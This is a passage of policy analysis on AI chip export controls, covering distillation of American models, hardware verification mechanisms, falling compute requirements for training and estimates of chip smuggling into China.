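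The same trend undermines rules based on training compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times more compute at run time is worth about five times more in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra obligations, could then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 if its user applied 10,000 times the usual compute to a task. When he wrote, many techniques stopped helping well before that point, though developers were quickly raising the limit. Users can also spread this work across many sites more easily than training. Models' capabilities would therefore depend more on chips, but fewer of those chips would need to be in the giant data centres that governments can find.

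*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code all set their thresholds by training compute and ignore the compute used to run models. It also rates 20 ways to monitor or restrict models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already operate, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A state with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud company that could refuse it service, so the main limit left is the number of chips it has.

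Chip control does least to prevent models from being copied. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and they propose an international ban on releasing models as capable as expert virologists. They want companies to protect their weights from terrorists and from insiders who believe in open access, but they consider protection against a superpower implausible. Such protection could take years of extreme effort and would drive away many of American companies' foreign researchers. If they are right, chip control can guarantee the United States a lead in how many copies of a model it can run, but not in the quality of its models.

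A competitor can also use distillation to imitate a model without stealing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so a company checking accounts one by one could easily miss the pattern. An advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation is the core of their strategy.

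Training on that much text takes very little compute. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of copied output would therefore need 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which 100 H100s could complete in about a day at the 30% efficiency used earlier. Real projects need more because they repeat and refine the process, but this estimate would have to be thousands of times too low before chip controls made much difference to this step.

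Imitation still requires chips. The imitator needs a good model to start from, which took a lot of compute to train, and more chips to serve the result to customers. The accusations also come from a competitor and from the government that runs the controls, and China rejects them. Nor does the number of exchanges show how much of a model's ability came from copying. But the practice would be hard to stop completely. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. Blocking the developers' own accounts doesn't prevent them from buying these logs.

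### Why military value cuts both ways

Military value gives governments their strongest reason to enforce chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two advantages that very advanced AI might bring. One would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. The other would upset deterrence, perhaps by revealing where submarines hide or by shooting down missiles an enemy fired in retaliation. Both are speculative, but believing they are possible is enough to make a government want to keep chips from its rivals and accept the lost sales.

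The same fear gives governments a reason to exempt themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips from rogue actors, but also say AI-enabled weapons and AI in military command are increasingly essential. A government that accepts both points will want strict rules for other people's chips and few for its own armed forces. Similarly, the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

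Even a small military exemption could defeat an agreement. If a country had 10 million H100-equivalents and exempted 5% of them for its military, those 500,000 chips would be more than enough for the 90-day training run in the earlier example. The parties would have to limit the exempt stock, or at least count the chips going into it, but armed forces may not want rivals to know even the number.

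How much chips matter also varies greatly between military uses. Searching a rival's software for flaws, sifting a country's worth of intercepted messages or running thousands of AI agents takes data centres full of chips, but a weapon needs far fewer to recognise its target. If the model on a drone needs 50 billion operations to analyse one image and has to handle 30 images a second, it needs 1.5 trillion operations a second. That is about 0.15% of an H100's peak, and well within reach of the processor in a modern phone. A military can also copy one trained model onto every drone in its fleet.

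The figures for the drone are illustrative, but the margin is very wide. Controls strict enough to cover its processor would also have to cover phones and cars, which almost nobody proposes. Chip control could therefore slow a rival's pursuit of the strategic advantages that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, while doing almost nothing to keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield.

Chip control also can't verify promises about how militaries use AI. If Trump and Xi did agree, as Bessent says, to keep humans involved in military decisions, counting chips would not show whether either country was complying.

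### How hardware could let rivals check a promise

Suppose two rivals promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute. Each would like to keep the promise if the other does, but neither can see inside the other's data centres. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could help each check that the other is complying. Designs range from a simple location check to a second computer sealed in with the chip.

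Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without building a device near the server that answers in its place. US legislators have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

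On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs, which its location doesn't show. In one design, each chip gets an allowance that runs down with use, and the chip stops working properly unless someone renews it. The metering circuit would be repeated 10,000 times across the chip so that disabling one copy would achieve little, and all the copies together would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has performance counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A simple count also wouldn't distinguish AI training from weather forecasting.

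A guarantee processor would monitor much more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as a small extra processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. It could record how much compute a training run used and sign the record cryptographically, so that inspectors could tell if anybody had altered it. They would not need access to the code or the data. Its software could also enforce rules, and the processor could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip if somebody opened the enclosure.

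A rival would have to trust the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. If somebody had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, though the scan would still have to reveal the change. Sampling would work even better against a backdoor that a designer or factory had put into every chip, because any sample would contain it. China would probably worry most about this kind of backdoor, since American companies design most of the leading chips.

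All of this applies only to chips that the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think verification would fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably pick out a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

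The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate used in the earlier example, 10,000 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^27 operations, which is too slow to be much of a threat. With 100,000, the run would take about 13 months, so an agreement would depend on finding the largest hidden sites within about a year.

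### What is ready

Few of the more ambitious devices exist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that many of those a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The table shows seven of these ratings.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Let inspectors see and count chips on site | Usable now |
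| Location verification by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Count a chip's operations | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Keep records that let inspectors replay parts of a run | Needs research |
| Guarantee processor | Sign claims about a chip's work and enforce rules | Needs research |
| Hardware off-switch | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
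| Joint approval of training runs | Require several parties' digital signatures before a run starts | Speculative |

The tools that work today mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. Software can identify AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers got that result with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who disguise their work. Physical inspection is the main exception. It is ready now and a treaty would depend on it, though inspectors can't be everywhere all the time.

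Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Enough chips in use would have them about 4 years after that. If the companies had started when his review appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments could demand these mechanisms because chipmaking is concentrated, but he thinks that concentration could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. The mechanisms might therefore become widespread just in time, or a year or two too late.

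The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret work may have gone further. The devices could also arrive later than the estimated dates, which assume that companies start promptly and don't need a second attempt after somebody breaks the first design. But the devices don't have to withstand every attack. Ansari notes that even a state with a specialised laboratory couldn't physically alter thousands of chips one at a time. He argues that against states it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Nuclear inspectors have roughly the same aim.

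States that need to act quickly could use cruder methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines on-chip mechanisms with tamper-proof cameras and inspectors. If these can't give enough assurance that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This could work with today's chips, but it would be very disruptive. A government that would agree to have its training runs counted might well refuse to turn off a data centre that also served its banks and hospitals.

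### Checking a promise and wanting to make one

Better devices make a promise easier to check, but they don't give a state a reason to make it. Suppose a state expects to gain b from an agreement that both sides keep. With probability p, the other side cheats without getting caught, and the state loses L. Admitting inspectors also exposes secrets and causes disruption, a loss of v. The state should sign if b is greater than p × L + v.

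With b = 10, L = 100 and v = 2, the state should refuse if p is 20%, because pL + v is then 22, which is more than b. If better verification reduces p to 5%, pL + v falls to 7 and the state should sign. Verification can therefore persuade a state to sign if it was refusing out of distrust. But a state that thinks it can win the race may expect mutual restraint to leave it worse off, which makes b negative. It should then refuse even if the devices work perfectly and v is zero.

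Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable checks to increase political will, because permitted work could continue while inspectors watched for prohibited work. In this notation, the checks lower v. That is plausible, but their paper covers only technical feasibility, not what happens after someone finds a violation. The ability to detect cheating gains a government little if nothing happens afterward.

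Some devices would also raise v. If foreigners can switch off a chip, they have power over the data centres that use it, and Ansari thinks many states would find this unacceptable. International nuclear inspectors cannot shut down a reactor. Governments could share control of the switch, so that a chip would stop only if most of them agreed, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Governments would find it much easier to accept devices that only report what a chip has done.

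Barnett and Scher argue that governments should now build the means to halt AI development, and use it "if and when there is sufficient political will". Their research agenda lists how to create that will as an open question. A serious AI accident might make two governments want an agreement within weeks. If they had not already put the devices into their chips, they would have to rely for years on little more than inspectors, cameras and the power switch.

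## How falling compute requirements weaken chip control

The frontier training run in the earlier examples takes 10^27 operations, which is about what 430,000 H100s can do in 90 days. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a model of a given quality, so a state that can't get enough chips today may later have enough without buying any more. How long chip control can hold that state back depends mostly on how fast the requirement falls. Estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

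### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a developer needs to match an older model. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019 a developer could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

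Language models are harder to compare. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and new models soon get nearly full marks on any benchmark (a standard test), so few benchmarks stay useful long enough to reveal a trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate the trend despite these problems. Researchers can pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them, or they can fit a statistical model of how compute, capability and time relate. Both estimates usually include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data explains much of the improvement.

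The best-known estimate of how fast compute requirements fall, about 3x a year, comes from Epoch AI's 2024 statistical analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the analysis found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year. The analysis covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It left out the later training that teaches recent models to reason at length before they answer, so it is now more useful as a record of past progress than as a guide to the current rate.

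*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, Q, and assumes that Q = k × ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a fixed Q falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) a year. The factor of 6 comes from estimates of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb.

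The weak point in the estimate is k, which measures the effect of compute. To isolate that effect, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series. Results from the Llama 2 family imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 4x a year, while those from Llama 3.1 imply 20x. Their full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

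*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once a model has reached it. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, fitted trend lines to the models that used the least compute to reach each of a dozen score levels between 2023 and 2025. The median line showed compute requirements falling 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights showed about 60x. A few models can greatly change the slope of such a line, and one line implied a fall of 30,000x a year. A critic suspected that two models that used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results, but excluding them still gave a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x.

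Newer work hasn't narrowed the range much. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only about 1.6x a year from better algorithms when data and model size stay fixed. That would fit Epoch AI's suspicion about data.

Some of the disagreement is probably about whose models to count. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that the least compute any model had used to reach a modest benchmark score fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If both declines took the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, compute fell about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, respectively.

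Governments trying to keep a capability out of reach should care about the fastest developer, wherever it is, which favours the higher estimates of how quickly compute requirements fall. But small developers' models may also be the most likely to do well on a benchmark and badly on anything else. A fall of between 6x and 20x a year seems a reasonable guess, though 3x would not be surprising.

### The delay that control buys

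Suppose a capability takes C operations to train today, and chip control limits a state to S, which is less than C. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year (here a rate of efficiency, not of growing agreement), it is C/g^t after t years. The state can train the model once C/g^t equals S, so the delay is

t = ln(C/S) / ln(g).

A state with 43,000 H100s has a tenth of the chips the example run needs. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, the state could do the run with those chips after about 25 months, or after about 7 months if it falls by a factor of 60 each year.

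The formula assumes that the state's own compute doesn't grow. If S grows by a factor of h a year while the requirement falls, the delay shrinks to ln(C/S) / ln(g × h). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware gets about 1.5 times better each year and that investment in it grows 2.5-fold, which together raise compute nearly fourfold. A state's compute would grow more slowly under strict controls, but it would rarely stop growing. The table gives the delay in months for a state that starts with a tenth of the compute it needs.

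| Yearly fall in the requirement | State's compute stays the same | State's compute doubles yearly | State's compute grows fourfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 6x | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| 10x | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 16x | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 60x | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Tighter controls add relatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the compute shortfall. Halving a state's fixed stock of compute adds less than five months if requirements fall 6x a year, and only two months if they fall 60x. Leaks do less damage for the same reason, since smuggling that doubles the stock shortens the delay by only the same amount. A state with a hundredth of the necessary compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

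The formula might understate how well chip control works, because some improvements mainly help those who already have a lot of compute. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the clearest case. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), transformers were about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations, by Epoch AI's reading, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that a developer with fixed compute would eventually stop benefiting from methods that need a larger scale. That developer might instead focus on methods that suit small training runs.

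This is a reason to expect a smaller g for a state short of chips. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a billionth of the example run, and the large savings that Mertens and colleagues found were in small models. For a state with tens of thousands of H100s, which can already train models at a scale close to that of recent frontier models, the correction to g is probably small.

### A lead and a danger threshold

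Defenders of chip control, including Sastry and colleagues, reply that efficiency helps the leaders too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can get a better model for a given budget, and the developer with the largest budget gets the best one. Leaders therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even as the old ones spread.

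Better methods don't reduce a leader's relative advantage in compute if both sides have them, whether efficiency improves 3-fold or 60-fold. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both become six times as efficient, the leader can still do ten times as much. Evidence from the frontier also suggests that this advantage matters. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, and the compute behind the top model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years.

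A fixed danger threshold is different because the follower can reach it without overtaking the leader. Suppose that training a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen takes 10^27 operations today. If the compute required falls 6x a year, a follower limited to 10^26 operations could train such a model in 15 months. By then the leader could train the equivalent of a 10^28 model with the chips it already had. It would still be ahead by a factor of ten, but the follower's model could guide an amateur through making the pathogen.

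The leader's better model may help with defence. Pilz and colleagues think advanced models could find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Anthropic used Mythos in much this way. With good defences in place, a follower needs a stronger model to do the same damage. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over someone with a superior model. The lead also matters less if performance has a ceiling, because once a model does a task about as well as anyone could want, more compute barely improves it and followers catch up.

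Using chips to stay ahead of China can therefore still work despite rapid gains in efficiency, although the lead may be short, but using them to keep a particular capability from everyone outside an agreement can't work for long. Its members would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute, as the comparison with nuclear material showed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that dangerous models could eventually need so few chips that governments would also have to find and monitor small clusters, which are far more numerous and easier to hide.

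This could happen soon after a capability first appears. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres with roughly 10,000 H100s or more. If the example run needs 430,000 H100s today and the compute required falls 3x a year, the run will need fewer than 10,000 in about 41 months. At 6x a year this would take 25 months, and at 60x it would take 11. Nobody knows whether such rates can continue over that range, but even the slowest leaves little time to negotiate a treaty and build its inspectorate.

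### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank IAPS, says that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. GPT-4 had come out about 21 months earlier, so the cost of matching it fell by a factor of nearly 4 a year. Better Nvidia chips account for part of that drop. But V3 may not have been the first model to match GPT-4 cheaply, so the true rate could have been higher.

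DeepSeek had trained V3.2-Exp by September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher uses. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, about 1,600 H100s could do that in 90 days. Export controls are very unlikely to keep 1,600 chips from a large country. The estimate of operations leaves out the experiments that preceded the run and most of the later training, but it is still less than a twentieth of the 10^26 operations at which the 2023 US executive order would have required a report.

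Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its compute. A commenter who thought the headline estimates were too high still predicted that it would take only about a thirteenth. Researchers can now check both forecasts, which would be more informative than fitting another trend to data from old models.

DeepSeek has not used these savings to overtake the American developers. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, describes a chart from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The chart puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025, its V4 Pro at about 800 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1,250. This is weak evidence for the size of the gap, because it comes from one person's notes on a chart by the government that runs the export controls. It is more believable that V4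 Pro trailed, since other measurements agree.

If the American lead is what matters, DeepSeek's record supports Pilz and colleagues' argument, because its models improved enormously but stayed behind American ones. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o, the American model at the start of the chart, which scored only about 100. Any capability that first became dangerous between those two models would now be within reach of a developer that American controls were supposed to constrain.

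### What the measured lags mean

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven months. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives a plausible explanation for the variation. At the start of each era, such as the arrival of reasoning models, one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it did so and catch up. Measuring the gap just before or after such an advance can therefore mislead.

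The average is close to what the delay formula predicts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that many Chinese developers face competitors with ten times their compute. With a tenfold gap, compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency rising tenfold a year, the table gives a delay of seven months. The earlier calculation gave 1.6 years for the same gap because it counted the time a follower would need to get enough compute for a run of the same size, and ignored the efficiency gains that would let a smaller run match the result. The agreement is only weak evidence for the formula, since other combinations of numbers would also fit, and Chinese developers differ a lot in how much compute they have.

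scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag usually measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Someone planning controls wants a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. That time could be longer than the lag if chip shortages are starting to hurt, as Tencent's and Alibaba's executives suggested in November, or shorter if the follower has just learned how to build a new type of model.

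For a danger threshold, how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier matters more. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, similar to the capability gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate was about three months. Four months is shorter than every delay in the table because a person who downloads a model doesn't need the compute to train it. If this continues, controls on training chips would keep a new capability from terrorists for about as long as the best-funded open developer takes to catch up.

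Chip control can still lengthen that time indirectly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If controls slow these developers down, everyone gets their open models later. But a single developer that has enough chips and publishes its models' weights can end the delay, and that developer could be American.

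### How much followers owe to leaders

Distillation makes the measured rates look faster than progress in methods alone would. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute needed to train the larger model first.

Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason. Scher includes them, on the grounds that followers will use existing models to train their own. Scher's choice is better for estimating how long a state must wait, since compute saved through distillation helps the state as much as any other saving. But it makes g depend partly on the leaders, and g would be smaller if they held back their models or kept others from copying the outputs. Distillation can't take a follower much beyond its teacher, so it does far more to help followers reach a danger threshold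 than to reduce the leaders' lead.

Some of the compute that appears to have been saved has only moved from training to use. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort and didn't count the compute they used for each answer. Scher argues that this extra compute rarely matters for catastrophic risk, and cites research in which models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The argument is convincing for a single attack, but less so for a campaign that needs thousands of AI agents working for months.

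### Chips for everything else

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. Developers also need chips for experiments, which may be expensive because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. A state short of chips can copy what others publish, but it will find fewer improvements of its own.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues on this basis that export controls hurt a whole industry more than they hurt any single training run. A country short of chips can still concentrate them on one excellent model, but it can't train many at once or try out new approaches cheaply. The United States would also keep the advantage in running copies of models that Parrack describes.

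*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one developer. According to CSIS, China could already match the largest American clusters, of about 100,000 chips, in early 2025. In the delay formula, S is what a single project can use, and a government can raise it quickly by taking chips from everyone else. CSIS expects pooling to stop working if a frontier training run needs millions of chips by 2030, but this argument, too, applies only to the frontier. A government that pools chips to match an older capability needs fewer of them each year.

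### Training across many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results. Methods that need less communication would let developers spread training across several distant sites. CSIS says Chinese developers are reportedly already doing this, but it thinks the approach needs further breakthroughs before it could replace a single large cluster.

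Distributed training doesn't change C, but it raises S by letting chips that were too scattered to be useful work together. Suppose a state has 20 hidden sites with 1,000 H100s each, and linking them wastes half their capacity, leaving the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. If the compute requirement falls 6x a year, the state could carry out the example run after 25 months, compared with 41 months using a single site. Efficiency gains and distributed training therefore each make the other a bigger problem for anyone enforcing a limit. As the total requirement falls, a state needs fewer sites, which are easier to coordinate and hide.

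Barnett suggests several countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory of clusters that inspectors don't monitor, or lower the size threshold for monitoring. Internet providers could look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though a competent state might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for the sites directly. A memory limit seems the most practical, since officials can check it when they register the hardware. Lowering the size threshold would bring universities and ordinary companies under inspection, the burden on civilians that sceptics of chip control expect.

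### Slowing the fall itself

Governments could try to restrain the research that reduces how much compute AI needs. Barnett thinks they would have to if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method that others have learned. Officials might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Only a fairly small number of people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without somebody noticing.

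Limits on AI research would probably fail against a state that hid its research in military laboratories. The limits would be even weaker if AI systems did the research, since inspectors can't interview every copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that automating research could also make compute requirements fall faster than they do now.

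Restricting research also takes much more agreement than refusing to sell chips. A few governments can withhold chips from a rival over its objections, but they can't stop its scientists from working on better algorithms. For chip control to keep a dangerous capability out of reach for many years, governments therefore need the cooperation of the states that it was supposed to let them do without.

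## Smuggling, rented computing power and chips already in place

Developers need fewer chips as their methods improve, and they can also get access to more chips than the controls are meant to allow. Chinese developers can get around American export controls by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries. Export controls also don't take away the chips they have already bought lawfully.

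### Estimating what nobody declares

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on known cases of diversion and the other on the Chinese resale market. In theory, both measure the same total, because a smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain outside China and then reach a user inside China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had described. They involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

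The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed that a dealer usually sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

A simulation turned these ranges into totals by picking a random value for each uncertain number, calculating the result, and repeating this many times to show how the results vary. The median was 530,000 H100e based on the diversion cases and 700,000 based on the resale market. Epoch AI averaged the two, giving more weight to the diversion cases because they include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third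 of China's compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

The real uncertainty may be wider than this. Averaging two estimates narrows the interval only if their errors have different causes and so partly cancel. These two estimates may share errors, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resale, and much of the evidence for both comes from the same few newspaper investigations.

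Most of the range comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that authorities or journalists have found. The total is the amount smuggled in known cases divided by this rate. Suppose the known cases brought 130,000 H100e into China, which is roughly what the medians on the diversion side imply. The total would then be about 160,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, 520,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.3 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's median for the detection rate is 25%, and its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a note puts the upper end at 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

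A large indictment could mean that there is more smuggling than people thought or that investigators are finding more of it, so new cases alone don't show how much smuggling there is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after one such case became public.

Even with a detection rate of 25%, the authorities may stop less than a quarter of the chips, because they detect some shipments only after the chips have reached China. For example, investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the records.

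Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's total is higher largely because it estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which has about 2.5 times the compute of an H100.

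### The cases behind the numbers

Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The charges are allegations, and the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China. Other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the servers in the scheme got there, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion arrived.

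The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the compute of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. American authorities have investigated the company for more than two years and put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Singapore is investigating whether it made false declarations about its server purchases, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. If the missing chips turned up in Southeast Asia, the compute in Epoch AI's known cases would fall by about 40%.

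Trade records offer a check that depends less on individual cases. A September 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference represents the same mix of servers as in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e.

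Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country. The gap may also include chips from the known cases, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so adding it to the 660,000 would risk counting them twice. The gap is still useful evidence because it comes from customs offices instead of dealers and prosecutors, and it also points to a problem measured in billions of dollars.

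There is much less direct documentary evidence. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian records. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total. Still, the contrast shows how much the large estimates depend on a few big allegations and on assumptions about smuggling that nobody has observed.

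The authorities could probably enforce export controls better with more money. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, had an enforcement budget of about $55 million. If the known cases are typical, a few large buyers handle most of the volume, so BIS wouldn't need to find every small dealer. But large schemes may be easier to notice, so the undetected trade could be quite different.

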